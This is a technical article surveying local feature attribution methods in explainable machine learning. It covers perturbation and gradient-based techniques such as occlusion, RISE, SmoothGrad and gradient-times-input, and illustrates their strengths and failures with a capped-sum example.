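# Local feature attribution methods: perturbation, sensitivity, decomposition and surrogates

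## What a local feature attribution is, and the four families

A local feature attribution explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model by giving a number for how much each feature of the input counted towards the output. A feature might be a column in a table of patient data, a pixel of an image or a word of a text. Attributions are among the main tools of explainable artificial intelligence, the branch of machine learning that aims to make the behaviour of models understandable to people. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe dozens of methods from the last decade and note that two of them applied to the same prediction often agree only in broad outline. Researchers commonly sort the methods into four families: perturbation, sensitivity, decomposition and surrogates.

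### Model, feature and reference

The trained model is a function f that takes an input x = (x1, ..., xd) and returns one real number f(x), the model's score. A classifier has one such function per class, and an attribution explains one of them at a time. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) interprets the score as the amount of evidence for or against the class. The classifier then makes its decision by checking whether the score passes a threshold or is higher than the scores of the other classes.

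A feature is any unit of the input that gets its own number, and the analyst chooses the unit. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the features can be the 50,176 individual pixels or a few dozen square patches. In text, they can be words, phrases or tokens (the word fragments that language models take as input). An attribution is the list of numbers that a method returns, one per feature. The literature uses "score" both for these numbers and for the model's output, f(x), which the feature scores explain. A positive feature score usually means that the feature raised the output, and a negative score that it lowered the output.

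Samek and colleagues illustrate this with a small neural network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. For one sample, the network predicted low strength. The attribution gave negative scores to the low cement content and below-average age, and a positive score to the large quantity of blast furnace slag, which partly offset the negative ones. Such a list is useful only to someone who knows what the features are, and "superplasticizer", unlike "cement" or "age", may mean something only to an engineer.

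Cement content is low only relative to some other value, and most methods need that value to be specified. The reference, which many papers call the baseline, is the input or distribution of inputs that represents "feature absent". In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution of f(x) as always relative to a reference x′. Their reason is that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Most models have no input that means "absent", so researchers use a substitute, such as a black image, a blurred copy of the image, a vector of zeros, the average of the data, or a set of examples drawn from the training data. The choice depends on the problem. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used zeros for handwritten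 digits, because zero is the background of those images, and the background frequencies of the four letters for DNA sequences.

### The capped sum

For a linear model there is little to argue about, since one can multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature and read off the products. Trouble starts when the function bends. About the smallest function that bends in an interesting way is the capped sum,

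f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2),

which adds two pieces of evidence and stops rising at 1. One might think of a spam filter that adds up the suspicion from two phrases in an email and cannot become more than certain. The input to explain is (1, 0.5) and the reference is (0, 0). The evidence comes to 1.5, the output is 1, and the output at the reference is 0. So there is a difference of 1 to account for, and the two features brought 1.5 between them. How to treat the surplus half is a matter on which reasonable methods differ. The reference matters as well: against (0.5, 0.5), where the output is also 1, there would be no difference to account for at all.

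Shrikumar and colleagues drew the capped sum as a tiny network and used the point (1, 1) to show saturation, where more evidence no longer changes the output. Sundararajan and colleagues used a one-variable version, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Written the same way, the capped sum is 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), a network with a single hidden unit. Moving the input from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5) makes the two features unequal, so a method can't reach a sensible-looking answer by symmetry alone.

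Two formal properties recur in arguments about attribution. A method satisfies completeness if its feature scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the reference. For the capped sum, this difference is 1. A method satisfies implementation invariance if it gives the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, even if their internal structures differ.

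### Local explanation, after training

A local explanation concerns one input, while a global explanation concerns the model as a whole. One global technique searches for the input that maximizes the score for a class, which yields a kind of prototype, such as a dog as the model has learned it. Samek and colleagues point out that a prototype is of little help with a particular case near the decision boundary, where one wants to know which features counted for the outcome and which counted against it.

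Local explanations can still reveal general patterns in a model's behaviour. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a winning entry in PASCAL VOC, an image-recognition competition, that recognised horses by a copyright watermark. Many of the horse pictures carried one, and neither the organisers nor the participants had noticed for years. A single attribution that highlights the watermark is enough to raise the suspicion that the model relies on it. Researchers later clustered many such attributions and found four strategies behind the "horse" prediction, two of which relied on the watermark.

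Attribution methods of this kind are also post hoc, meaning that they analyse a model after it has been built. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, reserve the word "interpretable" for such models and call a black-box model "explainable" if post hoc techniques could make sense of its predictions. Many other writers use the two words interchangeably.

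A readable model is its own explanation, but a post hoc attribution is separate from the model and can be wrong about it. Faithfulness is the degree to which the attribution is right. *Challenges for cognitive decoding using deep learning methods* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2021) defines a faithful explanation in general as one that accurately captures the model's decision process and thereby identifies the features most relevant to the prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In the horse example, an attribution that highlights the watermark looks absurd but is faithful, whereas one that highlights the horse would look fine but mislead. According to *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), false but convincing explanations are worse than obviously bad ones because they can lead to unsupported confidence in models.

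### The four families

Perturbation methods remove or alter features of the input, run the model again and measure the change in output. With a photograph, for example, one might cover a patch in grey and see how far the score for "dog" falls. These methods require only queries (submitting inputs and reading outputs), so they work on any model, whatever its internals.

Sensitivity methods instead measure how steeply the output changes with each feature at the input. A feature's score is the partial derivative of f with respect to that feature, or a quantity computed from it, such as its square. The analyst needs access to gradients, which are easy to compute for neural networks but not useful for decision trees, whose output is flat between jumps.

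A decomposition method treats the output as an amount to divide among the input features. Usually it works backward from the last layer of the network, splitting what each unit holds among the units that fed it, until the whole amount has been assigned to the input features. This requires the network's layers and weights, and a splitting rule for each type of layer.

Surrogate methods look for a simple model that behaves like the original near the input being explained. They generate many altered copies of the input, record the original model's output for each, fit a linear model or a small decision tree to the results, and read the feature scores from the fitted model. These methods also only need to query the original model.

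Surrogate methods alter inputs and rerun the model, as perturbation methods do. But a perturbation score is computed directly from measured changes in the original model's output, whereas a surrogate score is a property of a second model, which may fit the first one badly. Gradients and decompositions both usually involve a backward pass through the network, but a gradient is a rate of change, while a decomposition gives each feature a share of the output. Where the function is flat, as the capped sum is at (1, 0.5), the gradient is zero but the shares can be nonzero.

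### Where the division comes from

Earlier groupings were coarser. In 2017 Shrikumar and colleagues divided the field in two: perturbation approaches, which run the network forward once for each change, and backpropagation approaches, which send a signal back from the output in a single pass. This division is useful for comparing computing time, but it groups gradients with DeepLIFT, a decomposition method they designed so that a feature could get a non-zero score where the gradient is zero. In 2019 Samek and Müller used three groups: surrogates; "local perturbations", which included gradients because a gradient records the response to a very small change; and methods that propagate the prediction back through the model's structure.

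The four-way division appeared in two surveys of 2020. Samek and colleagues wrote of "four families" and chose them as examples that cover the range of current approaches, with no claim to have listed everything. Yuan and colleagues, who were writing about graph neural networks (networks for data such as molecules and social networks), sorted methods by how they obtain the importance scores and arrived at nearly the same four. Thomas and colleagues used them a year later for models that infer mental states from brain scans. The division then passed into the literature on language models with Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, and Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Usable XAI*. The names vary:

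| Survey | Perturbation | Sensitivity | Decomposition | Surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | occlusion analysis | gradient-based techniques | layer-wise relevance propagation | interpretable local surrogates |
| Yuan and colleagues | perturbation-based | gradients/features-based | decomposition | surrogate |
| Thomas and colleagues | occlusion analysis | sensitivity analysis | backward decomposition | interpretable local surrogate model |
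| Zhao and colleagues | perturbation-based | gradient-based | decomposition-based | surrogate models |
| Wu and colleagues | perturbation-based | gradient-based | decomposition-based | surrogate-based |

The sources mostly agree on these families but differ on some details. Thomas and colleagues add a fifth approach, attention, which consists of weights that a model learns during training to focus on parts of its input. They also report evidence that these weights do not give faithful explanations. In *SPES*, a paper on speech recognition and translation, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024) keep gradients, decomposition and perturbation but replace surrogates with "amortized" methods, in which a second network learns to produce attributions for any input in one pass. Papers also classify individual methods differently. SHAP is a widely used way of estimating Shapley values, which average a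 feature's effect over every subset of the other features. Samek and colleagues classify it as a kind of occlusion, while Zhao and colleagues classify it as a surrogate. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from the reference to the input, usually counts as a gradient method, but Thomas and colleagues list it among the backward decompositions they recommend.

This kind of disorder is common in the wider field. By 2021 there were so many taxonomies of explanation methods that Schwalbe and Finzel surveyed the existing surveys to unify them, in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In an October 2022 workshop paper, *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard reviewed ten taxonomies and judged every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Six methods appeared in more than one taxonomy, and the taxonomies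 disagreed about where to place four of them, including LIME, the best-known surrogate method. Søgaard also objected that "simplification" cannot be a separate class alongside perturbation and gradients, because one can use perturbations or gradients to simplify a model.

That objection also applies to the four families, and sorting methods by the source of the feature score, as above, only partly answers it. Søgaard's replacement classifies methods by whether they are local or global and whether they use forward or backward passes. It puts gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT in a single cell, which restores the two-way division of 2017 and its limitation. Søgaard also defines a local method as one that fits no parameters, but counts LIME, which fits a linear model, as local.

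Wu and colleagues offer some evidence that the differences between the four families matter in practice. When they considered which methods carry over from classification to text generation, the answer depended on the family. Perturbation and gradient methods extend fairly easily. Surrogate methods are harder to extend because few simple models could imitate a text generator, and decomposition methods need new rules for each architecture.

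The most recent alternative, from July 2026, is Sarpong and Commey's, which describes a method by five mathematical choices instead of by family: the value function (what the model is taken to output when only some features are present), the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of the altered inputs, and the conservation rule by which a network's output passes back through its layers. These choices do not match the families one to one. LIME and occlusion both depend on how one alters the input, and DeepLIFT needs both a reference and a conservation rule. Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". Their five choices are better than the families for tracing a disagreement between two attributions to its cause, since two methods from one family can differ in any of them. The families are still a quicker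 way to learn what a method does and what access it requires. Sarpong and Commey also present the methods in four families, but they use a different four: Shapley values, paths, gradients together with backpropagation, and perturbation.

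## Perturbation, or what changes when a feature is removed

The basic perturbation method is occlusion, which gives feature i the score

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ),

the output on the original input minus the output on a copy in which feature i has its reference value.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion to check whether an image classifier recognised the object in a photograph or only its surroundings. They covered one part of the photograph with a grey square, ran the network and recorded the probability of the correct class, then repeated this with the square at different positions across the whole image. These probabilities, arranged by position, form a heat map. Subtracting each from the original probability gives the scores in the formula. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features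 in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), a later variant fills the square with random pixel values instead of grey.

One of their photographs showed a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the network's first choice became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the classifier depended most on the wheel, but the most active group of units in the network's fifth layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork, so someone judging by those units would have picked the wrong part of the car as the most important.

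### Redundancy and double counting

For the capped sum at (1, 0.5), occlusion gives the first feature a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because removing it leaves min(1, 0.5) = 0.5. The second feature scores 0, because the first reaches the cap alone and removing the second leaves min(1, 1) = 1. The scores sum to 0.5, although removing both features lowers the output by 1.

The result is worse at (1, 1), where either feature alone is enough to reach the cap, so removing one doesn't change the output and both score 0. In the spam-filter example, an email with two suspicious phrases gets the maximum suspicion score, but occlusion gives each phrase a score of 0.

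The opposite failure appears when features work only together. For example, a model might output 1 if x1 AND x2 are both present and 0 otherwise, as a bank might approve only applicants with both a job and a clean credit record. Removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1. Occlusion has counted the same loss twice, so the scores sum to 2, although the difference to explain is again only 1.

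Both errors come from measuring each feature only while all the others are in place. Starting from the reference and adding each feature on its own produces different errors. The capped sum then gets (1, 0.5), which adds up to too much, and the AND model gets (0, 0). Removing features in groups helps if the analyst knows which ones belong together. In images, neighbouring pixels usually do, which is one reason for covering a patch instead of a pixel.

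### Filling the gap, averaging over masks, searching for a mask

A grey square is also a piece of image, and the network's reaction to grey enters the score. Prediction difference analysis puts many possible contents in the gap and averages the results. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed it in 2008, and Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted it to image networks. They slid a window of 10 by 10 pixels over the image, drew ten fillings for each position, and took the network's average class probability over those fillings as its output with the patch unknown. The score is a difference of log-odds,

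log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without the patch), where odds = p / (1 − p).

On this scale, a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.5 scores about 3.2, and a fall from 0.99 to 0.9 scores slightly more, although it is much smaller by plain subtraction. Since the windows overlap, each pixel gets the average score of all the windows that covered it.

The older version replaced the removed pixels with pixels from the same location in other images. Zintgraf and colleagues instead drew the replacements from a probability model of small patches, given the pixels around the gap. A patch then scores highly only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings. Their maps concentrated more tightly on the object than the older maps, which gave too much weight to pixels easily predicted from their neighbours. In an image of a cockatoo, the face counted for the class and parts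 of the body counted against it. They suspected that the body was evidence for the network's second choice, a white wolf.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, remove many regions at once. They multiply the image by a random mask M that keeps some parts and blackens others, and repeat this with thousands of possible combinations in play. The score of a pixel is the average output over the masks that kept it:

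S(pixel) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(pixel) = 1 ],

where ⊙ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. To make a mask, they draw a coarse grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. A mask drawn pixel by pixel would have far too many possible patterns to sample, and its speckle could provoke erratic outputs. In a photograph of sheep in which a network also detected a cow, the RISE map for "cow" pointed to the one black sheep.

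On the capped sum, with each feature kept half the time, RISE gives the first feature an average of 1 and the second (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. RISE detects the second feature's effect because half the masks that keep it remove the first. But a feature that the model ignored would still score 0.625, the average output over all masks. The scores are therefore good for ranking features but misleading as measures of how much each one contributes. Subtracting the average output over the masks that remove a feature would give ignored features a score of zero.

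Instead of averaging over masks, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a single good one. Their mask m holds a number for each pixel, from 1 (keep) to 0 (delete, by heavy blurring). In what they call the deletion game, they minimise

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f(Φ(x; m)),

where Φ(x; m) is the blurred image, the first term charges for every deleted pixel and the second is the remaining class score. The result is the smallest region whose loss destroys the score. A mirror-image "preservation game" finds the smallest region that suffices to keep it. They solve both by gradient descent, so this method, unlike the others here, needs the model's gradients as well as its outputs.

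The two games can give different answers. Suppose we apply them to the capped sum, using the reference (0, 0) instead of blurring, and set λ below 0.5. The deletion game removes both features, because only that brings the output to zero. The preservation game keeps only the first feature, because that is enough to hold the output at 1. A single score for the second feature would not show that it matters in the deletion game but not in the preservation game.

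A search of this kind also finds weaknesses in the network. Fong and Vedaldi's early masks added structured swirls along the rim of a cup and, in another picture, sharp shapes in the sky instead of deleting the pole that the network had recognised. Both changes lowered the score without removing the evidence. To make such masks less likely, they learned a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalised abrupt changes in it and jittered it at random during the search. The resulting masks could be tested as explanations of the network's output. In one picture of a truck, a rival method had highlighted the back bumper. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box over the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, whereas blurring a box placed according to their own mask suppressed it.

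### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing methods differ in only three choices: how the method removes features, which output it watches, and how it summarises the changes. The first choice turns the model into a function that accepts any subset S of the features. The second gives each subset a number u(S), such as the class score when only the features in S are present. There are 2ᵈ subsets of d features, too many to show anyone, and the third choice condenses them. Occlusion uses just u(all) − u(all but i). A few of the combinations are:

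| Method | Removal | Output watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | fixed value, such as zero or grey | class score | remove one feature or patch at a time |
| Prediction difference analysis | average over fillings suggested by the neighbours | class score, as log-odds | remove one patch at a time |
| RISE | set to zero | class score | average over masks that keep the feature |
| Meaningful perturbation | blur | class score | smallest region whose loss lowers the score |
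| LIME, on images | default value, such as grey | class score | fit a linear model |
| SHAP | average over values from the data | class score | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | values from other rows of the table | error over a whole dataset | remove one feature at a time |

In this framework, LIME and SHAP, which the surveys often place in other families, are removal methods with more elaborate summaries. The permutation test is global, and it differs from occlusion in how it removes a feature and what it measures afterwards. The choices of how to remove features, what to measure and how to summarize the results are independent, so one can also combine them in ways that existing methods don't. Covert and colleagues tested 80 methods, 68 of them new.

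Measuring a different output can change the result as much as using a different replacement for the removed feature. Classifiers usually convert raw class scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so the probability of one class may fall because the evidence for it has gone or because another class's score has risen. Zintgraf and colleagues compared maps for raw scores and probabilities on an image of an elephant for which the classifier's top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The three classes share most of their features, so their raw-score maps looked alike, but their probability maps differed and highlighted the ears, which distinguished the three classes.

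To see how much the removal rule matters, Covert and colleagues explained an income classifier's predictions for 256 people using different rules. Filling in default values, or values drawn uniformly from each feature's range, gave scores far from those of the other rules, which approximate the data more closely and mostly agreed with one another. Covert and colleagues also argue that blurring an image does not properly remove anything, because the output still depends on the blurred content. For example, a large, smooth object such as a mountain remains visible after blurring.

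### Inputs the model has never seen

All these methods assume that replacing a feature is equivalent to removing it, and that the model's output for the altered input is informative about its output for the original.

The first assumption fails, for example, on images of handwritten digits when removed pixels are replaced with zero. A background pixel that is already zero doesn't change, so it always scores zero. But as Covert and colleagues point out, the empty space at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9. Averaging over masks can't recover this evidence, because removal leaves those pixels unchanged.

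The best-known objection to perturbation concerns the second assumption. An altered input is often off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the model's response may reflect how unusual the input is. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain grey background. A classifier might call it a balloon, in which case the score measures the shape of the cut-out.

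Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection is too weak in its usual form, which is that one cannot tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the input was odd. They see no such ambiguity for a single trained model, since someone replaced the features and the prediction changed. Their own argument is based on people's expectation that an explanation reflects what the model learned from data. Suppose one trains a language model to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains its judgements by replacing the word with a mask token. Every score compares the real output with the output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in training. That second output depends largely on the model's initial random weights and the designers' settings, so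 retraining with a different random seed could change the explanation even if what the model learned from the data stayed the same.

This is the better argument because it explains how the measured change can be real and still mislead. How serious the problem is depends on how far the altered inputs lie from the training data. The problem also extends beyond perturbation methods. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that surrogate, gradient and backpropagation methods also depend on unnatural inputs, which for backpropagation occur inside the network's layers.

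One response is to fill the gap with plausible background using an inpainting model, a generative network that completes pictures. Covert and colleagues cite 2019 work by Agarwal and Nguyen in which this improved occlusion, meaningful perturbation and LIME on numerous metrics. However, the scores then also depend on what a second large model generates. If it paints the dog back in, removing the dog appears to have no effect.

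The more general version of this reply averages the output over the conditional distribution, that is, over the values the missing features could take given the ones that remain:

F(x_S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

Covert and colleagues prove that this is the only way to extend a model to partial inputs that respects both the laws of probability and the distribution of the data. It is hard to compute because every subset of features has its own conditional distribution. Zintgraf and colleagues used a simple normal distribution over small patches and still needed 20 to 70 minutes per image. Another approximation trains an extra model to reproduce the original model's outputs when features are missing. In the income experiment, this approximation came closest on average to the results of training a separate model for every subset, but it occasionally made large errors. Training a separate model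 for every subset is feasible with 12 features but not with thousands of pixels.

Conditional removal has a second problem, even when it is computed perfectly. Suppose a credit model uses an applicant's income in dollars and ignores a column with the same income in euros. Each column can be inferred from the other, so removing either one conditionally changes nothing and both score zero. Adding either column alone to an empty input gives it the full score, even the one the model ignores. Conditional removal describes the information in the data, while replacing a column regardless of the others describes what the model computes. Sarpong and Commey note that the two coincide only when the features are independent. Conditional removal can also make the problem of redundancy worse. In the digit experiment, removing single pixels this way had a negligible effect on the model, and the resulting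 maps were mostly noise.

The remaining reply is to train the model on inputs with gaps, so that they are no longer out of distribution. Hase and colleagues doubled each training batch by adding a copy of every text that had the same label but kept only 5 to 50 per cent of the words. The resulting models were much more robust to missing words, and lost 0.7 points of accuracy on average over six datasets. That loss is small for anyone about to train a text classifier, but the method doesn't help someone who must explain a model already in use, because retraining produces a different model.

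### Removing words and passages from prompts

For language models, the method usually goes by the name leave-one-out, and the watched output is the probability of a text that the model has already written. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), the model first generates a response to the full prompt. The experimenters then delete one word of the prompt, feed the same response back in and record the mean log-probability per token, L. The influence of word k is

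Δₖ = | L(prompt without word k) − L(full prompt) |.

With the absolute value, a word counts as equally influential whether removing it makes the response more or less likely. Most related work keeps the sign. For example, *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) removes one component at a time from the record of an AI agent's earlier steps and measures how much less likely the agent's later behaviour becomes.

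A prompt of n tokens needs n such deletions, which takes a lot of compute when prompts are long. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that all n values can be estimated to a chosen precision with a number of runs that does not grow with n. The proof requires a stability assumption about how quickly certain coefficients of the model's output function shrink. The paper tests this assumption and the method only on a small retrieval task.

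Removing whole passages is common in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. The off-distribution objection is weaker here than for single words, because deleting a word can leave a broken sentence, while a prompt with four documents instead of five is still ordinary. Redundancy is a bigger problem, because retrieved documents often repeat one another and the model may be able to answer without them.

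*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores to test where an answer came from. It sets negative scores to zero, converts the rest into shares, and credits a passage with supporting the answer if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. It attributes the other passages mainly to knowledge stored in the model's weights. On the capped sum, this rule can miss passages that support the answer. At (1, 1), which is like having two passages that each contain the whole answer, both scores are zero, so the rule attributes both passages to stored knowledge. At (1, 0.5), it credits the first passage and attributes the second to stored knowledge, although the second also supports the output.

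*Cited but Unused* (2026) provides evidence that leave-one-out scores are poor at identifying the source of a claim. It measures how well several methods separate claims by their source, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored 0.541 to 0.667 across six models, and removing the entire context scored 0.619 to 0.751. ContextCite, which fits a simple model to the effects of many random removals, scored 0.507 on the one model tested, with an interval that included chance. The paper's explanation is that when one passage is removed, a model can still produce the same answer from the other passages or from memory. Removing several passages together addresses the reliance on other passages, but deleting text from the prompt cannot remove what the model has memorised.

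## Sensitivity, or how the output responds to a very small change

Where perturbation methods replace whole features, sensitivity methods consider a change so small that the input stays practically the same. They start from the partial derivative

∂f/∂xᵢ = limit, as h → 0, of [ f(x with xᵢ + h in place of xᵢ) − f(x) ] / h,

which is the slope of the output in the direction of feature i. If raising xᵢ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, the slope is about 3. The gradient, written ∇f(x), is the list of these slopes, one per feature. Backpropagation, the algorithm behind the training of neural networks, computes the whole list in one backward pass, even for an image with 50,176 pixels. The basic method needs no reference.

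### Saliency maps

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained a single prediction by the gradient of a class probability. A positive entry in the gradient means that a small increase in that feature would raise the probability, and its size gives the strength of the effect. They tried this on a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations, with counts of 142 molecular substructures as features. When they ranked the substructures by average gradient over 4,512 test compounds, nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The five known to counteract them had a mean rank of 138. Epoxides generally make a compound more likely to cause mutations, but steroids are immune to this effect. The gradients were consistent with this exception, falling just below zero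 for almost all steroids containing an epoxide.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to deep image classifiers. The score for a pixel is the absolute value |∂f/∂xᵢ|, or the largest of the three absolute values if the pixel has red, green and blue components. The scores, arranged as a picture, form a saliency map. The maps also helped locate objects, even though the network was trained only on image labels, without boxes marking the objects' positions. In a 2013 competition, boxes derived from the maps had an error rate of 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner.

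Taking absolute values discards the sign, which is sometimes an advantage. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a ball, which has negative gradients if it is dark on a bright background and positive gradients if it is white on a dark one. They found the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white. They also recommend capping the largest values, because a few pixels with extreme gradients can leave the rest of the map almost black.

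### Sensitivity and contribution

Another common version squares the derivative. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the squared scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, ‖∇f(x)‖², rather than to the output. This sum measures how steep the function is at x. For a network that detects cars, sensitivity scores therefore identify what would make the image more or less of a car, not what makes it a car.

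Sensitivity and contribution can rank features differently even in a linear model. Suppose a model prices a flat at 50,000 per bathroom plus 2,000 per square metre, and the flat has one bathroom and 100 square metres. The gradient is (50,000, 2,000), the same as for every other flat. Each feature's contribution to the price of 250,000 is its coefficient times its value, which gives 50,000 for the bathroom and 200,000 for the floor area. The bathroom therefore ranks first by sensitivity but second by contribution. Sensitivity also depends on the units. If the area is measured in square feet, its coefficient falls to about 186, but its contribution is still 200,000.

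Simonyan and colleagues motivated their method with a linear model, in which they took the size of the coefficient wᵢ as the importance of a pixel. Smilkov and colleagues describe the product wᵢxᵢ as the pixel's contribution to the score. Both readings are reasonable, and someone deciding what to alter in the flat would want the coefficient. But it is a mistake to present a saliency map as an account of where the output came from.

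### Saturation

The gradient of the capped sum at (1, 0.5) is (0, 0), because a small change in either feature leaves the evidence above the cap. Its squares and absolute values are also zero. This correctly describes the effect of small changes, since the email would have to lose more than 0.5 of its evidence before the output fell. But it is useless as an account of what produced the output, because the two features produced all of it and neither gets any credit. This problem is called saturation. Occlusion at least gave the first feature 0.5.

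Baehrens and colleagues recognised the problem and proposed a partial remedy. If the gradient is zero because the input sits on a peak of the probability, the second derivatives show the direction in which the function bends most, although not whether the feature should go up or down. They acknowledged that this gives no meaningful explanation on a flat region, such as the one around (1, 0.5) in the capped sum, where the second derivatives are also zero.

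Inside a network, the cause is often a ReLU that outputs zero. Such a unit passes no gradient back, but it can still matter that the unit is off. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on DeepLIFT, shows this with a small example.

The capped sum, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), behaves the same way. Its hidden unit falls from 1 at the reference to 0 at (1, 0.5), and this drop accounts for the entire rise in the output. DeepLIFT bases its scores on this drop, while integrated gradients uses the function's slopes below the cap.

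### Shattered gradients

Even a nonzero gradient may describe the function only in a tiny neighbourhood of the input. A network built from ReLUs divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. The output is continuous at the border between two regions, but the gradient jumps. The capped sum has two regions, and moving from (0.49, 0.5) to (0.51, 0.5) raises the output from 0.99 to 1 while the gradient switches from (1, 1) to (0, 0). Samek and colleagues note that the number of such jumps can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the depth of the network.

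Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced values of the input in networks with a single input, random weights and 200 ReLUs per layer. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually from one value to the next. With 24 layers it resembled white noise, so the slope at one point was almost no guide to the slope at its neighbour. They also proved that, for typical pairs of inputs, the correlation between the gradients is 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers between the unit and the output, so it is below 0.001 after ten layers. Each input activates half the units in a layer, and only half of those are also active for the other input, so the share of active paths in common halves at every layer.

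The proof covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. With these and suitable rescaling, the correlation falls only as 1/√L. The evidence from trained networks consists of illustrations. Samek and colleagues fed a trained image classifier consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score. Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph by an amount too small to see and found that the derivatives for one pixel fluctuated widely, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly.

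### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εⱼ), with each εⱼ drawn from N(0, σ²),

where n is the number of copies and σ the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel. They found that a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and that more than 50 copies made little visible difference. In 200 randomly chosen images, the maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradients. They judged this by eye, since there was no correct map to compare with, and they allowed that the speckle in a raw gradient map might be a faithful picture of how the network decides.

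Because SmoothGrad averages gradients, it measures how a blurred version of f, rather than f itself, responds to a small change. For the functions considered here, the average gradient equals the gradient of this blurred function, whose value at x is the average of f over the noisy copies of x. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, makes a similar point when it calls the result slightly less local than the plain gradient.

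The capped sum has slope 1 below the cap and 0 above it, so each feature's score is the probability that the noise pushes the input below the cap. At (1, 0.5) with σ = 0.2, this is about 0.04 for both features, or two noisy copies in 50. With σ = 0.5, it is 0.24. The score is no longer zero, but its size depends on the noise level, and both features get the same score although one contributes twice as much to the sum.

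The noise can also push pixels outside the range of valid values, which brings back the off-distribution problem. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), these out-of-range samples add noise of their own to the map, with a share as high as 12.6 per cent in one experiment. The version of SmoothGrad in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) keeps every noisy image within the valid range.

### Gradient times input

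A simple step from sensitivity towards contribution is to multiply each slope by the value of its feature:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

*Not Just a Black Box* describes this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. It thus approximates occlusion with a reference of zero, using one backward pass. For another reference x′, one multiplies the gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ instead of xᵢ. As Samek and colleagues note, a feature then scores highly only if it differs from its reference value and the output responds to it. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020), following earlier work by Ancona and colleagues, calls the plain gradient a local attribution and the product a global one, where "global" refers to the feature's whole effect on this output.

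For the flat, the products are 50,000 and 200,000, which are the contributions. Montavon and colleagues show that the scores also sum to the output for any ReLU network without biases (constants added inside the units), because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. The capped sum has a bias, so that result doesn't cover it. At (0.4, 0.5), below the cap, the scores are 0.4 and 0.5 and sum to the output of 0.9. At (1, 0.5), both scores are zero because the slopes are zero, and multiplying them by the inputs still gives zero.

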